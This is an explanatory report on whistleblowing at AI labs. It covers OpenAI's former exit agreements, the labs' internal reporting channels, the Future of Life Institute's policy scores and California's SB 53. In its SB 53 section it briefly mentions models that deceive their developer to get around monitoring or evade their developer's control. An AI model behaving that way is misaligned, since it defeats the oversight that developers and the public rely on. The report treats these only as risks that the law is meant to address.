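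In 2023, Monolith Resources, a private energy and technology company, paid $225,000 over separation agreements that required departing employees to give up whistleblower awards. The agreements expressly allowed employees to file complaints with the government, but the SEC objected to the waiver because it removed a financial reason to come forward. If the complainants described OpenAI's contracts accurately, OpenAI's case closely resembled Monolith's.

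However, the rule protects only communication with the SEC about possible violations of securities law. An employee who thinks a model is dangerous can use it if the company also misled investors about the danger. The rule may not help her if the company told investors the truth, or if it stayed silent about a danger that securities law did not require it to disclose.

### What the complaint and Grassley's inquiry produced

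The complainants urged the SEC's commissioners to immediately approve an investigation and review OpenAI's efforts to fix the problem, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024). Stephen Kohn, one of their lawyers, told The Washington Post that the SEC had responded to the complaint. The newspaper could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation.

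The SEC normally keeps its investigations confidential, so it could have examined the agreements and closed the matter without telling the public. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) later reviewed OpenAI's record on whistleblowing, and it covers the disputes over the exit agreements but mentions no SEC penalty. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from advanced technology, was not specifically reviewing SEC cases, so the lack of any mention is only modest evidence that the complaint led to no penalty.

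In a separate inquiry, Grassley's staff asked OpenAI for records on July 19 and July 29, and he wrote to Altman on August 1. Grassley (2024) asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions and requested copies of the new agreements. He asked how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether the company had allowed it. He also asked about any SEC investigations of OpenAI over the same period, and requested answers by August 15.

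The question about permission was the most useful. Any requests for permission to talk to the government would have shown that some employees believed they needed the company's consent. A count of zero would have been harder to interpret, since employees who feared the company might not have asked.

Grassley was the senior Republican on the Senate Budget Committee while Democrats controlled the Senate, so he could request records from OpenAI but could not, on his own authority, compel the company to produce them. In October 2024, OpenAI published its policy for employees who want to raise concerns. In May 2025, Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers.

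OpenAI made the biggest change to its contracts on May 22, when it withdrew the standard non-disparagement clause. This was before the whistleblowers had filed their complaint and more than two months before Grassley's letter. Press coverage and anger among its staff were enough to prompt the change. These pressures depended on someone leaking documents to a journalist, which the agreements made risky.

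### Anthropic's renunciation and Meta's arbitration

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024. Severance agreements typically offer departing employees extra money in return for signing. An employee who declines gives up money she had not yet earned but keeps her vested equity, so the choice is less coercive than the one OpenAI gave its staff. The effect on public debate can still be similar, because both kinds of agreement can keep critics from speaking publicly.

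Meta has enforced such an agreement. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, published a memoir about the company, *Careless People*. Meta claimed that she had broken a non-disparagement agreement she signed when she left. It took the dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court and won an emergency ruling that barred her from promoting the book or disparaging the company. She reportedly faces a penalty of $50,000 for each breach.

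The ruling has visibly changed her behavior. At a public event in London in late 2025, she sealed her lips and gestured to her fellow speaker whenever the conversation turned towards Facebook, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. In 2026, her lawyer said he could not promote the book either.

An employee in Meta's AI division could reasonably take her dispute with the company as a warning, even though it was not mainly about AI model safety. The Future of Life Institute rated companies from 0 to 10 on whether they state explicitly that such agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. Anthropic and Google each scored 9, OpenAI 7 and Meta 0. Meta's score may partly reflect secrecy, because the institute gives a zero when it finds no information and Meta does not publish its full whistleblower policy. The institute also noted that the National Labor Relations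 Board, which protects workers' right to act together, had earlier found some of Meta's confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses illegal.

### What remains in OpenAI's contracts

For its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether their agreements contained clauses that could deter staff from disclosing AI risks. OpenAI answered that it had confidentiality clauses "that could impact some forms of public disclosure", with exceptions for reports made inside the company or to regulators. It said it had no non-disparagement clauses except in specific cases where it and an employee had entered a mutual agreement.

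If the contracts match this description, they no longer have the main defect alleged in the SEC complaint, because employees can go to a regulator without permission. Former employees can also say publicly that OpenAI is careless about safety, but they could still break their contracts by publishing the confidential test results that led them to think so.

The exception for mutual agreements is hard to assess because OpenAI did not say how many exist or who has signed them. If the agreements mostly settle individual disputes, they may affect few people. They would matter more if OpenAI often made them with senior staff, who are likely to know the most about its safety decisions.

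### Whether confidentiality justifies a ban on criticism

Companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. Transformer describes executives' fears that staff will release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing and that the company will become unmanageable. AI labs have another reason for caution, since the details of a dangerous capability could help someone misuse it.

These reasons support non-disclosure agreements much better than they support non-disparagement agreements. Suppose a former researcher writes an article arguing that the thresholds in a lab's published safety framework are too high. She has revealed nothing secret, but a non-disparagement agreement would forbid the article. Now suppose a former colleague writes an admiring article about the lab that describes an unreleased training method. He has given away a trade secret, but a non-disparagement agreement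 would not stop him because he criticized no one. A non-disclosure agreement would protect the secret and still let the researcher publish her opinion.

The worry about management applies more strongly to current employees, who may speak less frankly in meetings if they expect to read their remarks in a newspaper. But a company can treat private discussions as confidential, and it no longer has to manage people who have left.

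A company might also want protection from false accusations by a resentful former employee. Defamation law already offers some, although suing is slow and draws attention to the accusation. Settlements provide a better argument for non-disparagement agreements. An employee who has accused her manager of harassment may willingly promise silence if the company stops criticizing her to future employers. Such an agreement benefits both sides, but people whom an unsafe model could harm have no say in it, so it could still leave both sides free to speak about safety risks.

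Confidentiality terms can also silence people when they cover more than real secrets, and the more vaguely a company defines what is confidential, the more a non-disclosure agreement works like a ban on criticism. In the LessWrong discussion of Kokotajlo's decision, one participant said they had signed OpenAI non-disclosure agreements at least three times, including once to attend an event and once to give a talk, and considered them reasonable. Another replied that former full-time staff were often so unsure of what their agreements covered that they shared almost nothing about the company.

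Trade secrecy is an especially weak reason to keep information from the government. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, which the OpenAI complainants also cited, protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. But an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law may not be protected.

Staff may also have financial reasons to stay quiet when no contract requires it. In September 2026, a researcher named Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had worked there for four months, and employees' equity starts to vest after six, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He gave up his unvested equity by leaving, and he told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. A colleague with vested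 shares could criticize the company without losing them, but the criticism might lower their value.

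## Anonymous reporting channels at AI labs

OpenAI and Anthropic have published policies on how staff can raise concerns internally, and both accept anonymous reports. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese labs have disclosed much less about theirs.

The staff who run a lab's reporting channel answer only to the company, so a complainant at a lab has more reason than a federal employee to check who will receive her report and what they have promised to do with it.

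### OpenAI's Integrity Line

OpenAI (2026) says it opened its anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024, a month before the dispute over its exit agreements became public. That October, OpenAI (2024) became the first frontier AI lab to publish its policy on raising concerns. The current version, the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dates from January 12, 2026. The Future of Life Institute treated it as current in its July 2026 review of AI companies.

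OpenAI's policy covers employees, interns, agents, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. Contractors' staff should report to their own employer first unless the problem involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. The main text does not mention former employees, but an appendix extends protection to them, and to job applicants, suppliers and shareholders, where European Union law requires it. Former employees elsewhere, including in San Francisco, have no such assurance if they report a safety concern after leaving.

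An employee can use OpenAI's Integrity Line by voice or in writing. The Compliance team, which manages the line, can send an anonymous reporter questions through the software, and she can answer without giving her name. The team may ask to meet her, but she can refuse. OpenAI says it cannot access metadata, such as a computer's network address, that could identify her.

Two-way messaging fixes the main weakness of the payments clerk's unsigned letter, but an employee who uses it could still be identified. OpenAI's promise about metadata applies to the reporting software, and opening the line on a work laptop may still leave a record in the company's network logs. The details in her report can also reveal who she is.

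How OpenAI protects a complainant's identity also varies by country. In the European Union, it promises not to reveal the person's identity to anyone but authorized staff without their explicit consent, unless the law requires it. Elsewhere, it promises to share names only with people who need to know. In South Korea, the company may need to confirm the identity of someone who reports harassment, and in the United Arab Emirates, it may have to give a complainant's name to the government as part of an official investigation.

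### How OpenAI investigates misconduct

OpenAI sorts reports into two kinds, misconduct and AI safety concerns, and handles them differently. Misconduct means breaking a law, a regulation or a company policy, or creating a health and safety risk in the workplace. A report of misconduct goes through these steps:

1. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days.
2. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the report to a team, typically Compliance, Employee Relations, Security or Security Legal.
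3. An investigator collects documents and interviews the people involved.
4. The investigator or the team decides whether someone broke a law or policy.
5. The investigator discusses the findings with human resources and others who need to know, then reports to the appropriate manager to agree on the outcome and any discipline.
6. OpenAI tells the complainant when it has resolved the matter. It also promises an update within 30 days of the report, unless there are extenuating circumstances.
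7. After some cases, including those about harassment and retaliation, OpenAI may contact the complainant 30 to 45 days later to ask whether anyone has retaliated against her.

Many complainants to inspectors general would like to have the first and sixth steps. The 30-day promise covers only an update, and an investigation can take longer.

The fifth step leaves discipline to managers, as in government. This works less well when the accused is a senior executive, because the policy does not identify the "appropriate manager" in that case. OpenAI may notify its board's Audit Committee if the allegations are serious enough, but it does not commit to doing so.

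OpenAI's examples of misconduct include leaking to the media and taking company documents outside its systems, unless the law protects these actions. The teams that handle employees' concerns may therefore also investigate employees who have talked to journalists. An employee who has already spoken to a reporter has a reason to avoid the Integrity Line, even if her concern is serious.

### Why safety concerns get a review instead

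OpenAI defines an AI safety concern as a good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, other people or society. The company's examples include weak safeguards against a known risk, new dangers from a model's capabilities, and failure to comply with its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI prefers that staff raise these concerns in ordinary discussions about research and product launches, because judging them often takes a lot of background knowledge. But employees can take a concern to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. Compliance then reviews it with relevant experts. They may conclude that the appropriate people have already made the decision or are making it. Otherwise, they may pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (an internal body that advises leadership on risk) or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

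OpenAI's process is meant to establish whether the right decision makers are acting on sufficient information. The company states that the process "is not considered a formal investigation in nature".

Many safety concerns are honest disagreements, which is a good argument for handling them this way. If every disagreement led to interviews and a possible finding of misconduct, staff might argue less openly about risk.

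A reckless decision can still pass this review. If the leaders of the company in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical had read the test results and chosen to release the model anyway, the right people would have decided with enough information, and Compliance could close the concern. The review is most useful when leaders do not know about a problem, and offers little when they know about it and disagree with the employee. The employee could still report the company's false public statements about the tests as misconduct.

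OpenAI's targets of two business days and 30 days appear only in its procedure for misconduct. For safety concerns, it promises to tell the complainant when the review has ended but sets no deadline. An employee who raises a safety concern about a model due for release next week could therefore have a weaker claim to a prompt reply than one who reports expense fraud.

OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework as a safety concern but treats an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct, so a breach of the framework can fall into either category. An engineer might discover that colleagues released a model without a required test. The company should investigate if they skipped the test on purpose, but might only review the matter if they forgot. The engineer may not know which happened, and the purpose of an investigation is usually to find out.

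### Going outside OpenAI

OpenAI tells staff they can always report to an outside authority without notifying the company first. It names several, including Congress, the SEC and the California attorney general's hotline, which takes reports of potentially catastrophic safety problems. It still bans staff from disclosing trade secrets except where the law protects the disclosure. Only the European appendix to its policy discusses a possible right to disclose information to the media, and it limits that right to situations such as an imminent danger to the public or a failure to act on earlier reports.

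An employee who reports only through the internal channel can lose legal protection. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), published by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a German nonprofit that supports people in the industry who raise concerns, cites a Supreme Court ruling that the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation does not protect whistleblowers who report inside their company but not to the SEC. An engineer who believes that OpenAI misled investors about a test would therefore have to tell the SEC, not just the Integrity Line, to gain that protection.

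AIWI also compared the new policy with advice it had given OpenAI on the 2024 version and found that the company had at least partly followed 8 of the 13 recommendations, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the advice, so the advice may not have prompted all of the changes.

One improvement was that OpenAI gave Compliance the central role. Transformer had criticized the earlier arrangement because reports went through the legal team, which would also defend the company if a complainant sued. Staff can still report misconduct to Legal, and OpenAI has not explained how independent Compliance is from Legal, human resources and senior executives.

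AIWI also found that a complainant who disagrees with the outcome has no stated right to appeal or to go directly to the Safety and Security Committee, and that OpenAI does not say whether its promise not to retaliate is legally binding. Most American technology workers are employed at will, which means the company can dismiss them without giving a reason, and a voluntary promise may not change that. If it does not, an employee who loses her job would have to rely on a statute.

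### Anthropic's channel for breaches of its own policy

Anthropic's published policy covers much less, dealing only with suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary safety framework. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) notes that Anthropic handled other misconduct and legal violations under policies it had not made public. The reporting policy is mainly for employees and board members, though it also seems to cover research partners and organizations that test Anthropic's models.

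Anthropic first published the policy in December 2025. It issued a revised version to staff in February 2026 and posted it publicly on March 24.

Anthropic's transparency page, as updated on July 23, 2026, describes three main channels for safety concerns. Staff can report incidents involving harmful uses of the company's services through an emergency alert system and suggest safety improvements in a general forum. Anthropic describes only the third channel, for reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, as anonymous.

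Anthropic's promise to investigate applies to reports, so the informal questions that the February revision allows do not by themselves start an inquiry. This suits an employee who thinks she may have misread the policy and does not want to accuse anyone. But if the person she asks wrongly reassures her, the matter may end there, and the board may never hear of it.

Anthropic takes anonymous reports through software from NAVEX, a company that sells compliance tools. The complainant and the person handling the case can exchange messages. In 2024, complainants received a random password to log back in, and could use the site from a personal device or after leaving the company. Using the site from home avoids the employer's network logs.

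### Who receives a report at Anthropic

By default, reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy. When the policy came out in December 2025, that officer was Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders.

The officer is an awkward recipient for such reports because, under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted on July 8, 2026, the officer both approves decisions to develop or release models and interprets the policy. An employee who thinks a model's release breached the policy is therefore likely to be questioning a decision the officer approved. But few people know the policy better or can correct a mistake faster.

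Anthropic staff can instead send a report to at least one executive who does not work under the officer. If the report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one of the possible recipients must be a board member.

The second safeguard is stronger than the original arrangement, under which such reports went to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. She is the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and some employees might have hesitated to bring her a complaint about him. But the new wording does not require the director who receives reports to be independent, and the president has sat on the board, so she could still be the recipient.

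### What Anthropic does with a report

Anthropic commits to investigating every report promptly, documenting it and its findings, and correcting any breach it confirms. It gives the board quarterly updates on reports, whether or not it has substantiated them. If it substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly and may tell the public.

The quarterly updates to directors are more valuable because they include unsubstantiated reports. If five employees reported the same testing team in one year and the Responsible Scaling Officer dismissed each report for lack of evidence, directors who saw only confirmed breaches would not learn about any of them. With the quarterly updates, directors could notice the pattern and ask for a second opinion. How much they notice depends on how detailed the updates are, which Anthropic does not specify.

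Anthropic sets no deadline in days for acknowledging a report or telling the complainant the result. "Promptly" could mean a week or two months.

Two examples show how Anthropic's policy differs from OpenAI's. If an engineer reports that colleagues released a model without a required test, Anthropic has promised to investigate whatever the reason for the lapse, while OpenAI may only review the report if the lapse was unintentional. If all the tests were run but an engineer thinks the safety thresholds are set too high, an OpenAI engineer can raise this anonymously and get a review. An Anthropic engineer would apparently have to use the general forum or talk to a manager, because nobody has breached the policy.

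Because the channel covers only one policy, its scope also changes whenever the policy does, and an employee cannot use it to report the breach of a commitment that the company has withdrawn. Anthropic rewrote the Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and the Future of Life Institute criticized it for retreating from earlier commitments to pause development.

Version 3.4 did not change the reporting rules, but it restricted access to Anthropic's Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. Anthropic had previously shared the full text with all staff who had regular clearance. It now has to share the full text with at least 200 employees, and gives the others a version with minimal redactions. The company said some details were sensitive enough to restrict as it grew. Fewer people may now be able to spot an error in the redacted passages, and anyone who reports one anonymously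 is part of a smaller group of possible sources.

### What Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have disclosed

Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own. Its parent company's code of conduct, which covers contractors as well as employees, lists ways to raise concerns and bans retaliation. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Google said it also had several internal policies on whistleblowing. DeepMind staff can presumably read these, but outsiders cannot check their contents.

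Meta makes its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy available to its personnel and summarizes it in its public code of conduct. It also links to a hotline on the same commercial platform as OpenAI's Integrity Line. In the Institute's 2026 survey, Meta said it was developing a separate process for AI risks. The process would let employees anonymously report breaches of Meta's safety framework or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

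All reports under Meta's new process would end up with an internal governance function, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk. The chief AI officer leads the work that the reports would be about, and so has an even clearer conflict of interest than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Meta has not said publicly whether complainants could send a report to someone else.

xAI has published no policy either. It has stated that its employees have protections that let them tell government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety". Many AI dangers would not meet this description. A model that gives slightly too much help with a biological weapon may be dangerous for years without posing an imminent threat on any particular day. xAI gave the Institute more details of its internal process in late 2025, including who oversees it and how employees can report.

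### Mistral and the Chinese labs

The French lab Mistral says it has a formal whistleblower policy and an anonymous channel through which "users" can report potential issues or fraud. It has not published the policy, and it is unclear whether "users" means employees, customers or both.

Alibaba's code of ethics refers to whistleblower rules, tells employees to report violations of law or company policy to a compliance officer, and prohibits retaliation. The Future of Life Institute found no public whistleblowing policy at DeepSeek or Z.ai. Z.ai answered the Institute's 2026 survey but skipped the whistleblowing questions.

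Despite these findings, DeepSeek and Z.ai may have internal channels. But prospective employees cannot learn what protection they would have, and employees who do not know about a channel are unlikely to use it.

### The policies side by side

The table covers the four labs that have disclosed the most. Its entries on outside reporting at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are based on the Future of Life Institute's assessment of those labs' policies and survey answers.

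| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Compliance; for misconduct, also managers, HR, Legal or Security | Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive | Several options in Google's code of conduct | For AI risks (planned): a governance function, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk |
| Scope | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Google's code of conduct; other policies are internal | For AI risks (planned): breaches of the safety framework and catastrophic dangers |
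| Anonymity | Yes, with two-way messages | Yes, with two-way messages | No details published | Yes, in the planned process |
| Deadlines | For misconduct: 2 business days to acknowledge, 30 days for an update | "Promptly" | None published | None published |
| Board access | Compliance may involve board committees | Quarterly updates; a director can receive reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer | No details published | No details published |
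| Outside reporting | Any authority, without telling OpenAI | Information on outside authorities and the right to approach them | Information on outside authorities and the right to approach them | Information on outside authorities, with some gaps |

### How the Future of Life Institute scores the policies

The Institute rates each company from 0 to 10 on 29 items in five groups: reporting channels, protection of whistleblowers, investigations, oversight of the system, and provisions specific to AI. It took most of the items from an international standard on whistleblowing systems, guidelines by the International Chamber of Commerce, and the European Union's whistleblowing directive. It bases the ratings on public documents and the companies' own survey answers, which it collected until June 3, 2026, and counts missing information as zero.

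The late 2025 scores in the next table come from the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025). The last column shows the July 2026 totals, recalculated from the 29 published item scores by averaging the items in each group and then averaging the five group scores.

| Company | Late 2025 | July 2026 | July 2026, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
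| Google DeepMind | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Alibaba | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mistral | Not rated | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The recalculation matches the published total for most companies but not for Google, xAI or Mistral. For example, Google received 10 on all four AI items but 9 for the group. A 10 for the group would have moved it from second place to first.

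Part of Anthropic's improvement came from publishing its policy, which raised its score for accessibility from 0 to 10 between the two editions. Meta's total score more than doubled even though it still had not published its full policy.

All the companies did badly on oversight of their own systems, where the only score above zero was Meta's 10 for training. No company earned points for measuring how well its channel works, setting rules on how long to keep reports, or having an outsider certify the system.

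### Testing the scores against the texts

The Institute's score of 0 for OpenAI on "Anonymous Two-Way Reporting" looks like a mistake. The Institute defines this as fully anonymous reporting with secure communication between the complainant and investigators. OpenAI's policy describes exactly that, and AIWI had already credited the 2024 policy with it. The Institute also gave OpenAI 10 for having an outside company operate a reporting channel, presumably the same Integrity Line.

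A 10 on this item would raise OpenAI's total from 5.4 to 5.6, level with Google's published score and just behind Anthropic's.

OpenAI's score of 0 for protecting reports about AI risk to regulators and outside AI safety bodies also seems too low. Its policy names no specialist AI safety body, but it protects reports to any government authority and directs staff to a state hotline that accepts reports of catastrophic dangers.

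However, the Institute may have been too generous in giving OpenAI 10 for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, such as a direct line to a board committee. The policy's list of recipients includes no board member, and AIWI found no separate process for complaints about senior leaders. The Institute also used survey answers, so it may have had evidence that is not in the policy. If the score should be 0, correcting it would exactly cancel the gain from correcting the score for two-way messaging.

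Anthropic received 0 on the same item, although it promises that a board member can receive reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer. The promise covers only one executive, so it doesn't deserve full marks, but 0 seems harsh.

Changing one item in the reporting channels group from 0 to 10 moves a company's total by 0.25 points. The same change to one of the four items in the AI group moves it by 0.5 points. Only 0.3 points separate Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so their order means very little. The gap between these three and xAI is much too large for a few errors to explain, though it partly reflects how little xAI has disclosed.

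The evidence behind the scores also differs by company. Anyone can read OpenAI's policy and dispute its scores, as above. Google's scores, including its 10 for protecting employees who go to the media after other routes have failed, rest mainly on its survey answers. For Meta, the Institute lists a harassment policy and the survey as its main sources. A good procedure for harassment complaints may show that a company can run a hotline, but it is weak evidence of how the company would handle a warning about a dangerous model.

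The ratings also cannot show whether a company keeps its promises. The Institute has a separate indicator for culture and track record, and its review found that Meta's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement "undermined" the company's reasonable policy scores. An employee deciding whether to report would probably care more about how her company treated the last person who did than about its policy scores.

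### The campaign to publish the policies

In July 2025, AIWI began a campaign called Publish Your Policies. Its more than 35 signatories included former AI company employees, lawyers and academics. At the time, OpenAI was the only frontier AI lab that had published its whistleblowing policy.

AIWI's *AI Companies* sets out three levels of openness:

- **Level 0:** a company discloses little more than that it has a policy and a contact address.
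- **Level 1:** it publishes the policy itself, including who can report, how investigations work and what protection it offers.
- **Level 2:** it also publishes evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, the share that are anonymous and how many complainants later left the company.

AIWI wants every AI company to reach at least Level 1. It argues that these policies contain no trade secrets, and that companies in other industries, such as Heineken and the chip equipment maker ASML, already publish theirs.

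Publishing a company's whistleblowing policy would also help employees directly, because they could read it without anyone at work finding out. AIWI interviewed current and former staff and found that many did not know or understand their company's reporting system. One wrote that it felt "uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures. A former employee told AIWI that managers would automatically learn if someone took the company's training on whistleblowing. These accounts do not show how common the problem is, since AIWI gives no percentages and people who talk to a whistleblower group may be unusually worried.

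Publishing a policy could also weaken it, because a company's lawyers may remove generous promises from a document that regulators and courts will read. An internal policy with firm commitments would protect staff better than a public one full of qualifications, if employees could find and enforce it.

Rocket Drew reported in The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that one unnamed company had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. *Call on AI Companies*, a forum post for the campaign, argued that when internal channels fail, companies also lose the chance to fix problems early.

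Anthropic published its partial policy five months after the campaign began. AIWI praised it as the first major AI company to do so without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That praise is a little generous, since California's law requiring anonymous channels at large AI developers took effect two weeks later. Anthropic had also told the Future of Life Institute that it expected to share more, so the campaign may have influenced the timing more than the decision to publish.

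When Anthropic published its policy, four of the six major companies AIWI tracked had still not published theirs, according to AIWI: Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral. The Institute's July 2026 review found no full public policy at any of the four.

Level 1 is also harder to reach than it may appear. AIWI says a Level 1 policy should contain, for example, an appeal process and a clear statement that employees can enforce their rights. It rated OpenAI's 2024 policy as Level 1, but its review of the longer 2026 version found neither.

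None of the labs in AIWI's ratings has reached Level 2. Anthropic has committed to monitoring compliance with its reporting policy and to internal and external reviews, but it has not promised to publish the results regularly. The Future of Life Institute names Microsoft, which also develops frontier models, among the large companies that are open about their whistleblowing systems. Some of these companies publish annual statistics. A smaller lab might reasonably worry that publishing a count of two or three reports could help colleagues guess who made them. It could avoid this by combining several years' counts or publishing ranges.

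## State laws that protect AI employees

A lab can weaken a reporting policy that it wrote itself, but since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has set a legal minimum. Illinois has enacted a similar law that takes effect in 2027. New York's frontier AI law does not protect employees who report problems.

SB 53 replaced a more ambitious bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for legislators, lists the changes they made to satisfy opponents. Legislators dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

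### Which developers SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets the threshold for a frontier developer at 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue, including its affiliates', in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must tell covered employees their rights and may not retaliate against them, but only large ones must run an anonymous internal channel.

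Outsiders may struggle to tell which companies qualify, because labs seldom publish how much computing power they use. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026, and only OpenAI as a large frontier developer. Three days later, Kodama and Chen also listed Google and Anthropic among the developers that California and European rules govern. More companies may have crossed the threshold since then.

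### Which employees have special protection

SB 53 gives its broadest protection to "covered employees", those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control over a model that injures someone, and theft of a model's weights that causes injury or property damage. They also include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring.

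LawAI points out that a court could read this definition broadly or narrowly. The court might treat much of a lab's technical staff as covered employees, since an information security engineer, for example, helps prevent the theft of model weights. Or it might include only the few people who work on catastrophic risks.

Suppose three people at a lab in San Francisco see the same alarming test result: a biologist on the safety team, an engineer who designs the chatbot's menus, and a contractor paid to attack the lab's models in search of flaws. The biologist is almost certainly a covered employee, but the engineer probably is not. The contractor is not an employee, even though his job is to find dangers.

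### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
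- carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information already available elsewhere in a similar form and from lawful federal government activity. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

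LawAI objects that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify. Neither would a model that might kill hundreds of people in separate incidents. The limit on cyberattacks could exclude even more risks. In Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical, users could easily get a new model to plan and carry out attacks on critical infrastructure. The risk probably falls within this part of the definition if the model does the work alone after one instruction, but it falls outside if a human directs each step, however much damage the attack does. An employee who has seen only the test results may not know how attackers would use the model.

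The definition covers a wider range of models, because SB 53's provisions on employee reports refer to "foundation models", a category with no minimum computing power. The biologist could therefore report a danger from one of her lab's smaller models, as long as the lab has also trained or begun training a frontier model.

### What covered employees may report, and to whom

A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. She may also report a violation of SB 53's other rules, such as those on safety frameworks and false statements. She is protected even if she turns out to be wrong, as long as she had reasonable cause for her belief.

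A covered employee can make either kind of report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to look into the problem. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress. Journalists are not on the list, even when the danger is imminent.

A company may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a contract or policy that prevents these reports. As with the SEC's rule on confidentiality agreements, a company can break the law by signing such a contract, even if it never enforces it. A lab could no longer give the biologist an exit agreement that barred her from telling the attorney general about a catastrophic danger. But it could apparently still ask her not to criticize the company in public, because SB 53 does not protect public disclosure.

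Every frontier developer must also tell covered employees about these rights. It can either display a notice at work and give new and remote staff equivalent notice, or send every covered employee a written notice each year and make sure they acknowledge it.

### The anonymous channel

A large frontier developer must provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously on the same two subjects. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use it. The company must send her monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in the report.

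The quarterly rule prevents a middle manager from suppressing a warning, but it also means more people read the report and might recognize its author. If the lab opens the channel only to covered employees, those readers will have fewer possible authors to consider. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify the author of an anonymous report.

LawAI also found a gap between the two standards of belief. An employee may use the channel in good faith without the "reasonable cause" she would need to win a retaliation claim. If her hunch is sincere but poorly supported, and the company identifies her, she may have used the channel as the law intended and still have no claim under SB 53.

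The law does not define a "reasonable" process, so a company might route every report to its own lawyers or to an executive whose decisions employees are likely to question.

### What happens if the company retaliates

A covered employee who sues under SB 53 gets the same shift in the burden of proof as a federal whistleblower. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees. LawAI says she could also receive damages.

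An employee who sues under SB 53 can ask the court for a temporary order early in the case, for example to stop her dismissal. The judge must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and must consider how the company's conduct might frighten her colleagues. The order stays in force while the company appeals. This may be the most useful remedy in SB 53, because without it she may not return to work until long after the company has released the model she warned about.

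California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each violation of its whistleblower protections, according to LawAI. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in under eleven minutes. The fine for a large lab that breaks its own safety framework can reach $1 million, so the lab could face a penalty 100 times higher for skipping a test than for firing the person who reported it. An employee's lawsuit is therefore likely to deter retaliation more than the fine does.

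### The attorney general's part

The attorney general already ran a whistleblower hotline, and SB 53 lets covered employees use it. LawAI states that reports to the attorney general do not have to be kept confidential. However, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites an existing law that requires officials to keep a hotline caller's identity confidential during the initial review. That duty is weaker than a federal inspector general's, which has no end date.

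The public cannot obtain covered employees' reports through a state records request. The attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets or security.

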